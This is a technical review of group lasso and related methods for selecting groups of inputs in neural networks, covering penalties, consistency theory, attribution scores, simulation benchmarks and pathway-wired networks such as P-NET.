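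Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, keep ordinary gradient descent but write each group of weights as a product. In the simplest version, the product is w = γω, where γ is a single number called the gate and ω is a list of numbers, and they apply weight decay to both factors. For w = (3, 4), the penalty ½(γ² + ‖ω‖²) is smallest when γ and ω have the same norm, √5, and it then equals 5, the norm of w. Weight decay on the factors therefore amounts to a group lasso on the product, and Kolb and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same local minima. The weights of an unneeded group approach zero smoothly. Using D − 1 gates per group instead of one changes the penalty to ‖w‖^(2/D), which rises more slowly for groups with large norms.

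### Rescaling between layers

Gating works because many pairs of factors have the same product. An ordinary network has the same freedom between its layers, where it makes a penalty on the first layer alone meaningless. Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit,

f(x) = a · relu(wx)

where relu is the common curve that turns negative numbers into zero. The pairs (w, a) = (2, 1) and (0.5, 4) both compute 2 · relu(x), but the penalty |w| is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The pair (0.01, 200) reduces it to 0.01 and still computes the same function. At w = 0 the function itself disappears, so the loss plus λ|w| has no minimum. Making λ larger does not help. The weight that one finds after training then depends on when training stopped.

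A squared penalty on the later weights fixes the scale. With both strengths equal to 1 and aw = 2, the total penalty is

w + a² = w + 4/w²

The penalty's slope, 1 − 8/w³, is zero at w = 2, where a = 1 and the penalty is 3. The pair (0.5, 4) has a penalty of 16.5. Luo and Halabi add a squared penalty on all weights for this reason. In *GRIP2*, Zou and Tian (2026) add one to the layers after the first. With that penalty in place, they consider the norm of an input's column a faithful measure of the input's activity.

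In the example, making the penalty on a eight times as strong changes the best pair for the same function to (4, 0.5), which doubles the norm without changing what the network computes. Even at fixed penalty strengths, w grows only as the two-thirds power of the product aw, so an effect eight times as large has a weight four times as large. Norms from networks trained with different penalties are therefore not comparable, and even within one network a ratio of norms is not a ratio of effects. *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) likewise warns that an input with small first-layer weights may still affect the output strongly. The weight also depends on the input's units. Recording a dose in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the input by 1,000 and divides the weight it needs by 1,000, so analysts usually rescale all inputs to a common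 spread before training.

The same freedom can be useful for prediction. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) proves that, for its type of network, strengthening the penalty on the features need not worsen the rate of prediction error, because other parameters can make up for the lost scale. The proof requires the penalties to stay in proportion to each other and the parameters to stay bounded.

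### Over-shrinkage and concave penalties

Once a second penalty prevents free rescaling, the network has the same shrinkage problem seen in regression. Luo and Halabi note that networks with lasso-type penalties tend to include many false positives.

Some methods replace the group lasso with concave penalties, which pull small groups towards zero but do not shrink large ones. Under the minimax concave penalty (MCP), the pull on a group of norm t is λ − t/a until t reaches aλ, and zero beyond that, where a is a constant chosen by the analyst. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) keeps the full pull λ until t = λ, then gradually reduces it to zero at t = aλ. The table shows a group's norm after thresholding, for λ = 1 and a = 3.

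| Norm before | Group lasso | Group MCP | Group SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Concave penalties can add local minima, but a network's loss already has many, and the selected inputs depend on how training moves among them. Luo and Halabi show this in a simulation with 4 relevant and 16 irrelevant inputs. Starting from new random weights for each value of λ gave erratic selections. Starting with no inputs and lowering λ step by step kept the network at the same sparse model until it suddenly included every input. Only starting with all inputs and raising λ gave a fairly smooth sequence of models.

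The one-unit network suggests why removed inputs have trouble returning. When w = 0, the squared penalty drives a to zero as well. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is proportional to a, so it also goes to zero, and nothing moves w away from zero, however useful the input would be. The problem is less extreme in larger networks, where a removed input can return through hidden units that other inputs keep in use. Still, a pathway may be missing from a trained network because of the order in which the analyst tried the penalties.

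### What mathematicians have proved about selection in networks

Dinh and Ho (2020) proved a selection theorem for networks with one hidden layer and the S-shaped activation function tanh in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*. They then extended it to deep networks in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They count an input as significant if changing its value can change the output of the true function. A method is selection-consistent if, as the amount of data grows, the probability approaches one that the columns of all significant inputs are nonzero and all other columns are exactly zero.

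Their method is the adaptive group lasso, but it starts with a training run under the ordinary group lasso instead of a least-squares fit. In the simplest version, a column's penalty factor in the second run is one divided by its norm after the first, so a column with norm 2 gets the factor 0.5 and a column with norm 0.01 gets the factor 100.

The proof starts from the set of all weight settings that compute the true function. In each of them, the columns of significant inputs have norms above some fixed positive number, because otherwise the function could not depend on those inputs. Setting the columns of irrelevant inputs to zero lowers the penalty without changing the function. As the data grow, the first run therefore approaches settings in which these columns are zero, and their penalties in the second run grow without limit.

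Both facts still hold for pooled columns if a group counts as relevant when at least one of its members is. The argument should then extend to human-defined groups, although Dinh and Ho state it only for single inputs. It would guarantee that the list of pathways is correct in the limit, but not that most genes in a listed pathway matter.

The assumptions are strong. The true function must be a network of the same design, with all weights in a bounded range, which also limits rescaling. The fit must reach the global minimum. The activation function must be analytic, a smoothness condition that tanh meets and relu does not. The inputs must also vary enough that no two are perfectly correlated.

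Convergence may also be slow. Up to constants, the irrelevant columns in the first run shrink at the rate (log n / n)^(1/(4(ν − 1))), where ν is an unknown number that depends on the shape of the loss. For n = 10,000, this gives 0.17 if ν = 2 and 0.56 if ν = 4.

Dinh and Ho knew of no consistency result for the plain group lasso in networks. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, have since proved one for a network that first multiplies the inputs by a square matrix. They put group lasso penalties on the rows and columns of this matrix, and a zero column removes an input. Their theorem allows far more inputs than observations, but it assumes, roughly, that the penalty on the irrelevant parts of the fitted network is either zero or above a certain minimum. An analyst cannot check this without knowing which parts are irrelevant.

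Other guarantees depend on large samples or a simpler design. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a guarantee for an algorithm that estimates first-layer weights from averages over the data, if the number of observations is at least a constant times p², where p is the number of inputs. For 10,000 genes, p² is 100 million. In *Sparse Neural Additive Model*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2023) give every input its own small network, add up the outputs and treat all the weights of each small network as one group. They prove that a suitable penalty can select exactly the right inputs and recover the effect of each. However, an additive model cannot represent effects that arise only when two inputs are combined. Giving each pathway its own small network would allow combinations within a pathway but not between pathways.

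### Bayesian group priors

A penalty applies the same λ to every group. In automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method, each input instead has its own unknown scale, which the data help to determine. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, write the prior for the weight from input i to hidden unit j as

w_ij ~ Normal(0, σ² s_i²)

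where σ is common to the whole layer and s_i belongs to input i. If the data favour a small s_i, all the weights that leave the input are small together. Giving all genes in a pathway the same s turns this into a prior for a human-defined group.

Priors in this family differ in how they treat the scale. The spike-and-slab prior multiplies it by a switch that is either 0 or 1. The horseshoe prior instead uses a positive number drawn from a distribution with much of its probability near zero and a long tail. Like the concave penalties, it shrinks weak groups a lot and strong groups very little, but it never gives exact zeros.

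Cui and colleagues use what scientists know about a problem to set such priors. The usual spike-and-slab prior switches each input on independently with probability p. For 10,000 inputs and p = 0.05, the number of active inputs has mean 500 and standard deviation 22, so the prior practically rules out 300 or 700. A geneticist who only knows that the number lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000 cannot express this with a fixed p. They therefore put a prior directly on the number of active inputs, and this prior can be flat over that range. It also makes whether one input is active depend on the others, so including the right inputs makes it easier to remove wrong ones.

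They then adjust the scales so that networks drawn from the prior explain a realistic share of the variation in the outcome. For example, a single gene may explain only 1% of the variation in a trait. In their experiments, networks with this prior predicted more accurately than networks with existing priors, both on public data sets and in a genetics application. The prior encodes how many inputs matter and how much they explain together, so the network still has to learn from the data which inputs matter.

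A prior can also help set λ. Wolinski and colleagues chose λ so that weights drawn from the implied prior vary as much as the random starting weights of a standard network. In their experiments, which included the group lasso, the best λ was consistently 10 to 100 times smaller than the value from this rule. They conclude that the rule gives a usable order of magnitude but may penalise too strongly.

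### Four kinds of group score

A group score can come from the weights alone or from running the trained network on data. The main kinds are:

- **Weight norm:** ‖W_G‖, the length of the group's pooled columns.
- **Ablation or permutation:** the change in the output or the loss when the analyst replaces the group's inputs with their averages (ablation), or shuffles them among the examples while keeping the members of the group together (permutation).
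- **Grouped Shapley value:** the average gain from adding the group to a set of other groups, over all orders in which one could add them.
- **Gradient attribution:** the sum over the group's members of a score based on how the output responds to small changes in each input.

For m groups, the Shapley value is

φ_G = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · (v(S with G) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets of other groups and v(S) measures how well the network predicts when it has only the groups in S. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of groups, about a million sets for 20 groups and about 10⁹⁰ for 300 pathways, so large catalogues require sampling.

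Integrated gradients, a common gradient attribution, compare an example x with a baseline x′, such as an average patient:

attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The formula tracks how the output changes along a straight line from the baseline to the example and assigns each input its share of the total change. The result depends on the baseline, so Erion and colleagues average it over baselines drawn from the training data and call this version expected gradients.

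Ablation scores and Shapley values measure different things when groups interact. Suppose the output is the product of two independent inputs from different pathways, each with mean zero and variance 1. Replacing either input with zero removes the whole output, so each pathway has an ablation score of 1, even though the output's total variance is only 1. If v is the share of this variance that the network explains, each pathway has a Shapley value of ½. Both results are correct, but adding the ablation scores would count the same effect twice.

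When attributions within a group are summed, those with opposite signs can cancel. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, study models that add up one contribution per input, with optional terms for pairs. They first add the contributions of a group's members for each example, then take the absolute value and average over examples. Taking absolute values before adding would ignore cancellation. In one of their simulations, two strongly correlated inputs had opposite effects, and the pair scored lower than either input alone. Their medical example is age and medication, which tend to rise together while one increases the risk and the other lowers it.

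The order of adding and taking absolute values also matters for large groups. Suppose one pathway has 100 genes that each contribute +0.1 or −0.1, independently and at random, and another has four genes that always contribute 1 each in the same direction. Taking absolute values first gives the large pathway a score of 10 and the small one a score of 4. Adding first gives about 0.8 and 4. Bosschieter and colleagues say that a larger number of members does not artificially inflate their score, but for independent contributions like these it still grows with the square root of the group's size.

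A score is much weaker evidence when training has shaped it. Erion and colleagues penalize the attributions themselves, for example to make the average attributions of interacting genes similar. If the trained neural network then assigns similar importance to interacting genes, that similarity is largely a result of the penalty. They also report better prediction of drug response on test data, which is separate evidence that the gene network was useful.

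### Two identical inputs

Correlated inputs cause a problem for all of these scores. In the simplest case, two inputs always have the same value x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is also x. A linear model can fit this perfectly with weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), or any other pair that adds up to 1. If each input is its own group, the group lasso penalty is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so neither the data nor the penalty favours one over the other.

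The table compares their scores. Ablation sets an input to its mean, which is zero, and measures the mean squared change in the output. The Shapley values use the reduction in squared error as v.

| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, separate groups | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating the first input | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ablating the second input | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ablating both together | 1 | 1 |
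| Shapley values of the two inputs | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Norm of both weights as one group | 1 | 0.71 |

Ablating the first input raises the error by the input's full variance in one fit and by a quarter of it in the other. In the even fit, the two separate ablations add up to 0.5, half of what the pair contributes. Ablating both inputs together gives the same result in either fit. The weight norm differs between the fits even for the pair as a whole, although the two models give identical predictions on all possible data.

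Other penalties favour one of the fits, but for reasons unrelated to the inputs' roles. A group penalty on both inputs together is lower for the even fit (0.71 against 1), as is weight decay (0.5 against 1). A concave penalty such as the sum of √|w| is lower for the one-sided fit (1 against 1.41). The remedies for over-shrinkage therefore tend to keep one of two interchangeable inputs and drop the other. Bosschieter and colleagues use a type of model that splits the signal evenly between highly correlated inputs, and describe this as a design choice.

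Separate ablation also tests the model on inputs that never occur. The weights (6, −5) also fit the data perfectly, but with them, ablating the first input changes the output by 36 times the variance of x. A penalty rules out these weights because their penalty is 11 instead of 1, so penalised models are less prone to such extreme scores. In a network with hidden layers, though, the training data do not determine the output when two inputs that always agreed in training differ.

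Pooling the two inputs makes the ablation score reliable only if they belong to the same human-defined group. If one is a gene in pathway A and the other a gene in pathway B, the fit (1, 0) attributes everything to A, while (0.5, 0.5) attributes half to each. The pathway scores are then as arbitrary as single-gene scores, and only ablating A and B together gives a stable score.

Even the meaning of relevance becomes unclear when two inputs are identical. Zou and Tian call an input active if it carries information about the outcome that the other inputs do not. Under this definition neither of the two identical inputs is active, although together they determine the outcome completely. Zou and Tian note that when correlation is strong but imperfect, many sets of inputs predict almost equally well, and the chosen penalty strength determines which set the network uses. They therefore average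 each column's norm over many penalty strengths and shapes, and subtract the score of a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no link of its own to the outcome. If the knockoffs are valid, this comparison limits the expected share of false discoveries. But a valid knockoff of either identical input has to equal the original, so the comparison cannot show that either input matters.

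## Tests on data where the relevant groups are known

A researcher who generates a data set chooses which groups of inputs affect the outcome, and can then check whether a method finds them. The true positive rate, or power, is the share of the relevant groups that the method selects. The false discovery rate is the expected share of irrelevant groups among those it selects. If 20 groups matter and a method selects 10 of them plus 2 irrelevant ones, its power is 50%, and 2 of its 12 selections (17%) are false. A low false discovery rate alone does not show that a method works, because a method that selects nothing makes no false discoveries.

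### Dropping a group of noise

The simplest test is whether a network drops a group unrelated to the outcome. Li, Nuechterlein and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks*, using ten inputs grouped into five pairs. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units on 10,000 generated examples to predict whether the total number of ones in four of the pairs was odd or even. The fifth pair was noise.

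Their algorithm goes through the groups in random order. It trains each group's first-layer weights under a group lasso penalty and measures how much the loss would rise if the group were disconnected. If the average rise is below λ, it sets the group's weights to zero permanently. After about 100 passes through the data, the algorithm had removed the noise pair and kept the other four pairs. This selection is entirely correct, but it comes from a single trained model, and Li and colleagues did not run a competing method on the task.

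The odd-or-even task is impossible for a linear model, because the inputs predict the answer only when all eight are combined, but it is easy in other respects. Once the network has learned the rule, disconnecting any relevant pair reduces it to guessing. This raises the loss from near zero to at least 0.69, far more than the threshold λ of 0.0001. Eight binary inputs have only 256 combinations, so the training data contain each one about 39 times. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, report a similar success on a smaller problem with 400 examples and three inputs, where a group penalty on the network's first layer removed the one irrelevant input.

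Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on real data without known answers, although one experiment comes close to having them. In images of handwritten digits, they treated each of the 28 rows of pixels as a group. The top and bottom rows are usually black, and the network removed these first. It then removed every other row in the middle. With 8 rows left, it still recognised 94% of the test digits, compared with 98% for a network that used all 28. Ordinary gradient descent with the same penalty almost never removed a row, even across a hundred values of λ.

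The missing middle rows contain information about the digit, but their neighbours contain nearly the same information. Li and colleagues note that keeping the odd rows would be as reasonable as keeping the even ones. A dropped group may therefore be irrelevant or merely redundant, and only the black border rows are clearly irrelevant.

### Correlated inputs

Zou and Tian designed a much harder test for their method, GRIP2, which averages the norm of each input's first-layer weights over many penalties and compares this average with that of an artificial copy of the input, called a knockoff. They generated 20,000 examples with 500 inputs each, and every fifth input was relevant. The outcome was the sine of a weighted sum of the 100 relevant inputs, plus noise with five times the variance of the signal, so even a perfect model could explain only a sixth of the variance. Inputs d places apart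 had correlation ρ^d. At ρ = 0.8, each relevant input sat between two irrelevant ones that correlated with it at 0.8 and could be mistaken for it.

A group in this test is the set of first-layer weights of one input, so the test concerns single inputs and not human-defined groups. (Zou and Tian mention Deep-gKnock, a method from 2021 that selects whole groups of inputs, but did not include it in their comparison.)

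They compared GRIP2 with four other ways of scoring inputs against knockoffs:

- the order in which inputs enter a linear lasso model as its penalty is lowered
- DeepPINK, a network with a special layer in which each input competes with its knockoff
- a gradient-based score
- a Shapley-type score

All the methods kept the false discovery rate within its target. The theory guarantees this when the exact distribution of the inputs is known, as it is in a simulation, so the power is more informative. With a target of 10%, GRIP2's power stayed stable as the correlation rose, while the power of the other methods fell, most steeply above 0.6. At a correlation of 0.8, GRIP2 had the highest power and DeepPINK selected nothing. Averaging the other methods' scores over several random starts brought only small and inconsistent gains.

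In a second test, Zou and Tian used real measurements from smartphone sensors and generated the outcome with a random network that depended on a fifth of them. The knockoffs were now only approximate. GRIP2 still stayed within its target, while DeepPINK and the lasso often exceeded theirs. But beforehand, Zou and Tian had removed near-duplicate measurements, grouped the rest into strongly correlated clusters and kept one from each. This made the problem manageable but removed the cases where attribution is most ambiguous.

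Correlation does harm in both tests because it links relevant inputs to irrelevant ones, but correlation within a relevant group can make the group easier to find. Lifshitz, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2025) show this in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* with GroupFS, which learns the groups itself and does not use an outcome. They started from points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. Inputs 1 to 5 were noisy copies of the first coordinate, inputs 6 to 10 of the second, and inputs 11 to 20 were pure noise.

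GroupFS learns a table that assigns inputs to groups and a gate that controls how much of each group passes through. Its loss is lower when the gates keep inputs whose values change smoothly between similar examples, and when similar inputs are assigned to the same group. Lifshitz and colleagues tested it on data with two planted groups and added noise, varying ρ, which controls how closely copied inputs follow their original coordinate, from 0.6 to 1. The method separated both groups from the noise at every value tested, and its final training loss was lowest at ρ = 1.

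These results fit Bach's theorem for the linear case, in which selection fails when irrelevant groups correlate too strongly with active ones. For a set of pathways, successful selection therefore depends on whether the correlations are mostly within pathways or between them.

Bosschieter and colleagues studied how correlation affects the score of a group that is already in the model. They used additive models built from boosted decision trees, not neural networks, and simulated a million examples with two inputs, x and z. In one experiment the outcome depended only on x and some noise. When x and z were nearly uncorrelated, z had almost no importance, but as the correlation rose to 1, its importance rose to half the total. The combined score of x and z stayed constant. As with two identical inputs, pooling the scores corrects the error only if x and z belong to the same human-defined group.

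In another experiment, the outcome depended on whether x was larger than z. This time the pair's score fell as the correlation rose, approaching zero as the correlation approached 1, even though x and z still determined the outcome completely. Their opposite contributions largely cancelled in the score, so a low score does not show that the outcome is independent of the group.

### Groups that are partly wrong

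None of these studies tested a neural network with some inputs assigned to the wrong human-defined group. In the closest experiment, Lifshitz and colleagues gave GroupFS too few or too many groups. Fully separating the 20 inputs takes 12 groups, one for each of the two planted groups and one for each of the ten noise inputs.

With only two groups available, the method grouped noise inputs with relevant ones. It still found most of the relevant inputs, but its false discovery rate rose. With three to about twelve groups, it almost always recovered the planted groups perfectly. Beyond that, it still selected the right inputs but began to split the planted groups, so its groups matched them less well.

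Lifshitz and colleagues measure the match between a learned group and a planted one by dividing the number of inputs they share by the number that are in either. They add up the best match for each planted group and divide the total by the number of learned groups that contain relevant inputs (or by two, if that is larger). Suppose the method finds one planted group exactly and splits the other into groups of three and two. The best matches are then 1 and 3/5, and the score is 1.6/3, or 0.53. The selected inputs are all correct, but an explanation that lists the groups would present one factor as two.

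The selection rule made the task easier. Lifshitz and colleagues kept the highest-ranked groups until these covered at least ten inputs, the number of relevant inputs in the simulation, which an analyst with real data would not know. When the method keeps exactly ten inputs, each relevant input it misses is replaced by an irrelevant one, so power and the false discovery rate contain the same information.

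GroupFS can also move an input to another group during training. A group lasso with fixed human-defined groups cannot, so wrong groups could affect it quite differently. The best evidence on this is still Huang and Zhang's linear simulations, in which the group lasso did worse than the lasso when the groups were four times too broad.

People have to name learned groups themselves, with no correct names to check against. On data about 395 school students, GroupFS put absences, past failures, romantic relationships and plans for higher education into one group, which Lifshitz and colleagues describe as related to motivation. Clusters based on the three highest-ranked groups matched whether students passed mathematics in 61% of cases. The lowest possible figure for two clusters is 50%, so these groups are only weakly related to passing.

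### Answers from medicine and chemistry

For some real data, experts know roughly which inputs matter. Zou and Tian tested GRIP2 on mutations of HIV that make the virus resistant to drugs. The inputs recorded which mutations each virus had, and they checked GRIP2's selections against a published list of positions in the viral protein where treatment selects for mutations. They repeated the analysis 50 times for each of seven drugs, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. The last column of the table gives the average overlap between the selections from different repetitions, where 1 means identical selections.

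| Method | Power | False discovery rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% | 0.53 |
| Lasso | 19.1% | 3.7% | 0.51 |
| Shapley-type score | 7.0% | 2.9% | 0.73 |
| Gradient-based score | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.96 |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

GRIP2's lead over the lasso is about one standard error. It had higher power than the lasso for four drugs, equal power for one and lower power for two. For indinavir, it found 37% of the listed positions and the lasso found 22%, but 7.9% of GRIP2's selections were false, which is above the target. DeepPINK has a perfect value in the overlap column because it never selected anything, so stability alone is a poor measure of quality.

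The network in this experiment had a single hidden unit, so each input had only one first-layer weight and the group penalty reduced to a penalty on individual weights. The experiment supports averaging over penalties but gives very little evidence about group norms in larger networks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization*, used chemistry to determine which groups were relevant. They trained networks to predict how strongly a compound inhibits a protein, using pairs of similar compounds that differ greatly in strength, typically by a factor of ten or more. The data covered six proteins, with 63 to 216 compounds each.

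The atoms in each pair of compounds fall into only two groups, those that both compounds share and those that differ. An atom can be shared in one pair and differ in another. The group lasso acts on two lists of weights, one for each group, which the network uses to predict the difference in strength within a pair. A separate output predicts the strength of each compound. The penalty can therefore drop either group as a whole, but it cannot pick out a particular chemical structure.

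Shi and colleagues judged the explanations by a direction score, which counts a pair of compounds as correct if the differing atoms have a higher average attribution in the stronger compound. They compared networks trained with and without the group lasso on three of the proteins, using integrated gradients, class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM and Gradient × Input. CAM scores each atom by its activity inside the network, and Grad-CAM also takes gradients into account. Gradient × Input multiplies an input by the gradient of the output.

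| Attribution method | Increase in direction score with group lasso | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 47.13% | 0.0002 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.83% | 0.0059 |
| Gradient × Input | 15.4% | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.49% | 0.0098 |

All four methods improved, but the p-values overstate the evidence. Each comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on ten pairs of average scores, one for each minimum share of common structure from 50% to 95%. Compounds that share at least 95% of their structure also share at least 50%, so the ten averages reuse many of the same compound pairs and are not independent, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. If the three proteins were the units of analysis, this test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.25. The p-value for CAM may also be a misprint, since an exact two-sided test on ten pairs cannot give one below about 0.002.

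The chemical answer key also rests on the assumption that the differing atoms account for the whole difference in strength. But a small change can alter how the shared part of the molecule sits in the protein, so Shi and colleagues call the atom labels a heuristic benchmark. The key divides the atoms in the same way as the training loss, but both sets of networks used this loss, so it does not explain the gain from the penalty. Better prediction might explain part of that gain. In one network design, the group lasso lowered the average prediction error from 0.305 to 0.267, and a network that more accurately predicts which compound is stronger should also tend to get the direction right more often. Shi and colleagues also warn that their random splits are likely to put very similar compounds into both the training and the test data, which makes the results look better than they would be on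 new chemistry.

In medical data, the relevant groups are often unknown. Bosschieter and colleagues predicted a symptom of depression in 521 adolescents over 1,396 visits, using measurements sorted into nine groups such as sleep, personality and brain activity. Five groups scored higher than the best single measurement. This is a weak test of the grouping, because any collection of useful measurements can outscore its individual members, whether or not they share a meaning.

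Bosschieter and colleagues also compared their ranking with those of two permutation methods. All three methods put the group for life events and trauma and the group for personality traits in the top two places. Their own method ranked tests of memory and reasoning third, while the permutation methods ranked them fifth and seventh. They prefer third place because other research links these abilities to depression. That makes their ranking plausible, but if we use existing research to choose the right ranking, the data add little to what that research already shows.

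### Small samples

None of these studies varied the number of examples while keeping everything else the same. Their simulations also had plenty of data, with 1,000 examples per input in the odd-or-even task and 40 in the test with 500 correlated inputs. Gene studies often have far fewer examples than inputs. A study of 10,000 genes would need 400,000 patients to reach 40 examples per input.

Li and colleagues applied their method to one data set with far more inputs than examples. It had 9,647 eye-tracking measurements for each of 64 children, half of whom had a diagnosis of autism. Each group held the measurements from one of the 109 pictures and videos the children had watched. With only 11 groups left, the network classified 78.13% of the held-out children correctly. Linear or logistic regression on all the measurements classified 81.25% correctly, a difference of two children.

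The study aimed to shorten the session, and the result suggests that a shorter one might do nearly as well. Nobody knows which of the 109 groups matter, so the result doesn't show that the 11 selected are the right ones. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data, the average overlap between selections was 0.73 for the network, 0.78 for the lasso and 0.82 for a group lasso for logistic regression, so the network was slightly less consistent than the simpler models.

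### What simulated data cannot show

The planted groups in these simulations have the structure that the methods are designed to find. In the odd-or-even task, every member of four groups matters and no member of the fifth does, which is the ideal case for a group penalty. In the crescent data, the members of a planted group are noisy copies of the same coordinate, and GroupFS rewards grouping similar inputs. But the genes in a real pathway may do quite different things and belong to several pathways, and perhaps only three out of fifty affect the disease.

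A group planted in simulated data also needs no interpretation, because the researcher knows exactly what it does. In an applied network, much of the question is whether a gene list called "cell division" corresponds to anything the network has learned about cell division. A simulation that takes the lists as correct cannot test this. It is more useful for ruling methods out, because a method that fails on clean, separate groups with thousands of examples is unlikely to succeed on overlapping pathways with 200 patients.

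A more demanding simulation would use real gene measurements and pathway lists. The researcher would make an artificial outcome depend on a few genes from several pathways, then move some genes to the wrong lists and reduce the number of patients step by step. The smartphone experiment combined real inputs with an artificial outcome, but only for single inputs. Even the full simulation would test the methods on an invented rule, and a real disease might depend on the pathways differently.

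## Networks wired by biological knowledge

Biologists tie weights to human-defined groups more often than researchers in other fields, because public databases already list the genes of thousands of pathways. The resulting networks are usually called "visible" or "biologically informed" neural networks, and most use a mask to tie hidden units to named pathways. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks, 46 about cancer.

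### P-NET step by step

One of the most cited examples is P-NET, which Elmarakeby and colleagues presented in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021). As the cancer charity Damon Runyon explains, it uses a tumour's mutated genes and gene copy numbers to predict whether a prostate cancer is primary or metastatic (has spread). The data came from 1,013 patients. The network works as follows:

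1. Each of 9,229 genes has three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and lost copies. This makes 27,687 inputs.
2. A gene layer has one unit per gene, which receives only that gene's three inputs.
3. Five more layers contain 3,073 pathway units, from specific pathways up to broad processes such as the immune response. The wiring comes from Reactome, a public pathway database. (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, give the number of pathways as 3,007.)
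4. Each of these layers makes its own prediction, and P-NET averages them.
5. After training, an attribution method gives every gene and pathway unit a score.

Between layers, P-NET multiplies the weight table W, entry by entry, with a mask M of zeros and ones:

h_next = g((M ⊙ W) h + b)

Suppose pathway 1 contains genes A and B, and pathway 2 contains B and C. The rows of M are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the rows of W are (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.4, −0.6), the masked rows are (0.5, −0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4, −0.6). For a tumour where A and C are active, the two pathway units receive 0.5 and −0.6. Without the mask, they would receive 1.4 and −0.3, because each would also take input from a gene outside its pathway.

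The mask also makes the network much smaller. Connecting every input to every gene unit would take about 256 million weights, while P-NET has 27,687 at this step. Elmarakeby and colleagues report that P-NET predicted better than other machine-learning models, including dense networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

The training loss adds up the errors of every layer's prediction, with more weight on later layers, so each layer learns to predict the disease state directly. A unit called "DNA repair" therefore learns whatever combination of its genes best separates metastatic from primary tumours, which may not indicate how well a tumour repairs its DNA. The gene layer's prediction also enters the average without passing through any pathway unit, so the pathway layers do not account for the whole result.

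P-NET computes the scores with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input and traces the difference in the output back through the network. Some of the high-scoring genes were already known to play a role in advanced prostate cancer. Others were new candidates, including MDM4, whose protein inhibits the tumour suppressor p53. Elmarakeby and colleagues tested MDM4 in laboratory experiments on cells, and the results supported its role in advanced disease.

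### What a node means in other designs

DCell, an earlier network by Ma and colleagues, predicts how well a yeast cell grows from its genes. It follows the Gene Ontology, a database that arranges biological processes in a hierarchy, and gives each process several units. DrugCell, its successor for predicting drug response, has six units per process, according to Selby and colleagues. *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* uses a similar design with 2,086 processes, on the grounds that one subsystem of the cell can have several functions. In such networks, only the block of units has a name, and the units within it are interchangeable, so a reader cannot interpret "the fourth unit of DNA repair". A group score has to be computed for the whole block, for example by ablating all its units together.

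VEGA, by Seninge and colleagues, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden values and then reconstructs the input from them. The part that compresses (the encoder) is dense, while the part that reconstructs (the decoder) has a mask. If z_p is the hidden value for pathway p, the reconstruction of gene j is

x̂_j = Σ w_jp z_p, summed over the pathways p that contain gene j

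The value of the cell-division unit can depend on any gene, but the unit can only help to reconstruct genes on the cell-division list. Training therefore pushes it to summarise how those genes vary together. This summary is closer to what biologists mean by pathway activity than the value of a unit trained to predict a disease, although the genes may vary together for other reasons, such as differences between laboratories.

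da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, built the reverse design. Each pathway has its own small encoder, which receives only data on the pathway's genes and outputs one number, and a decoder then reconstructs all the data from these numbers. The cell-division unit now depends only on cell-division genes, but it may learn to summarise whatever they reveal about the rest of the cell.

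In expiMap, Lotfollahi and colleagues replace the strict mask with a penalty on genes outside the pathway's list. In its simplest form, the training loss gains the term

λ Σ_p Σ_(j not in p) |w_jp|

A gene outside the list can join a pathway if including it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty. This makes it possible to correct an incomplete list from the data, but the pathway's name may no longer fit. If a unit called "cell division" starts with 50 listed genes and gains 30 others, a reader needs the final list of genes and their weights to know what the unit represents.

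ParsVNN instead removes connections from a network wired by the Gene Ontology, using a group lasso and a penalty on the number of connections in use. According to Selby and colleagues, the pruned network was simpler than DrugCell, used up to 90% fewer genes and predicted significantly better on five data sets. A pathway that survives pruning is useful to the network at the chosen penalty strength, but one that disappears may be either irrelevant or redundant, because another pathway may contain the same information, as with the missing rows in the digit images.

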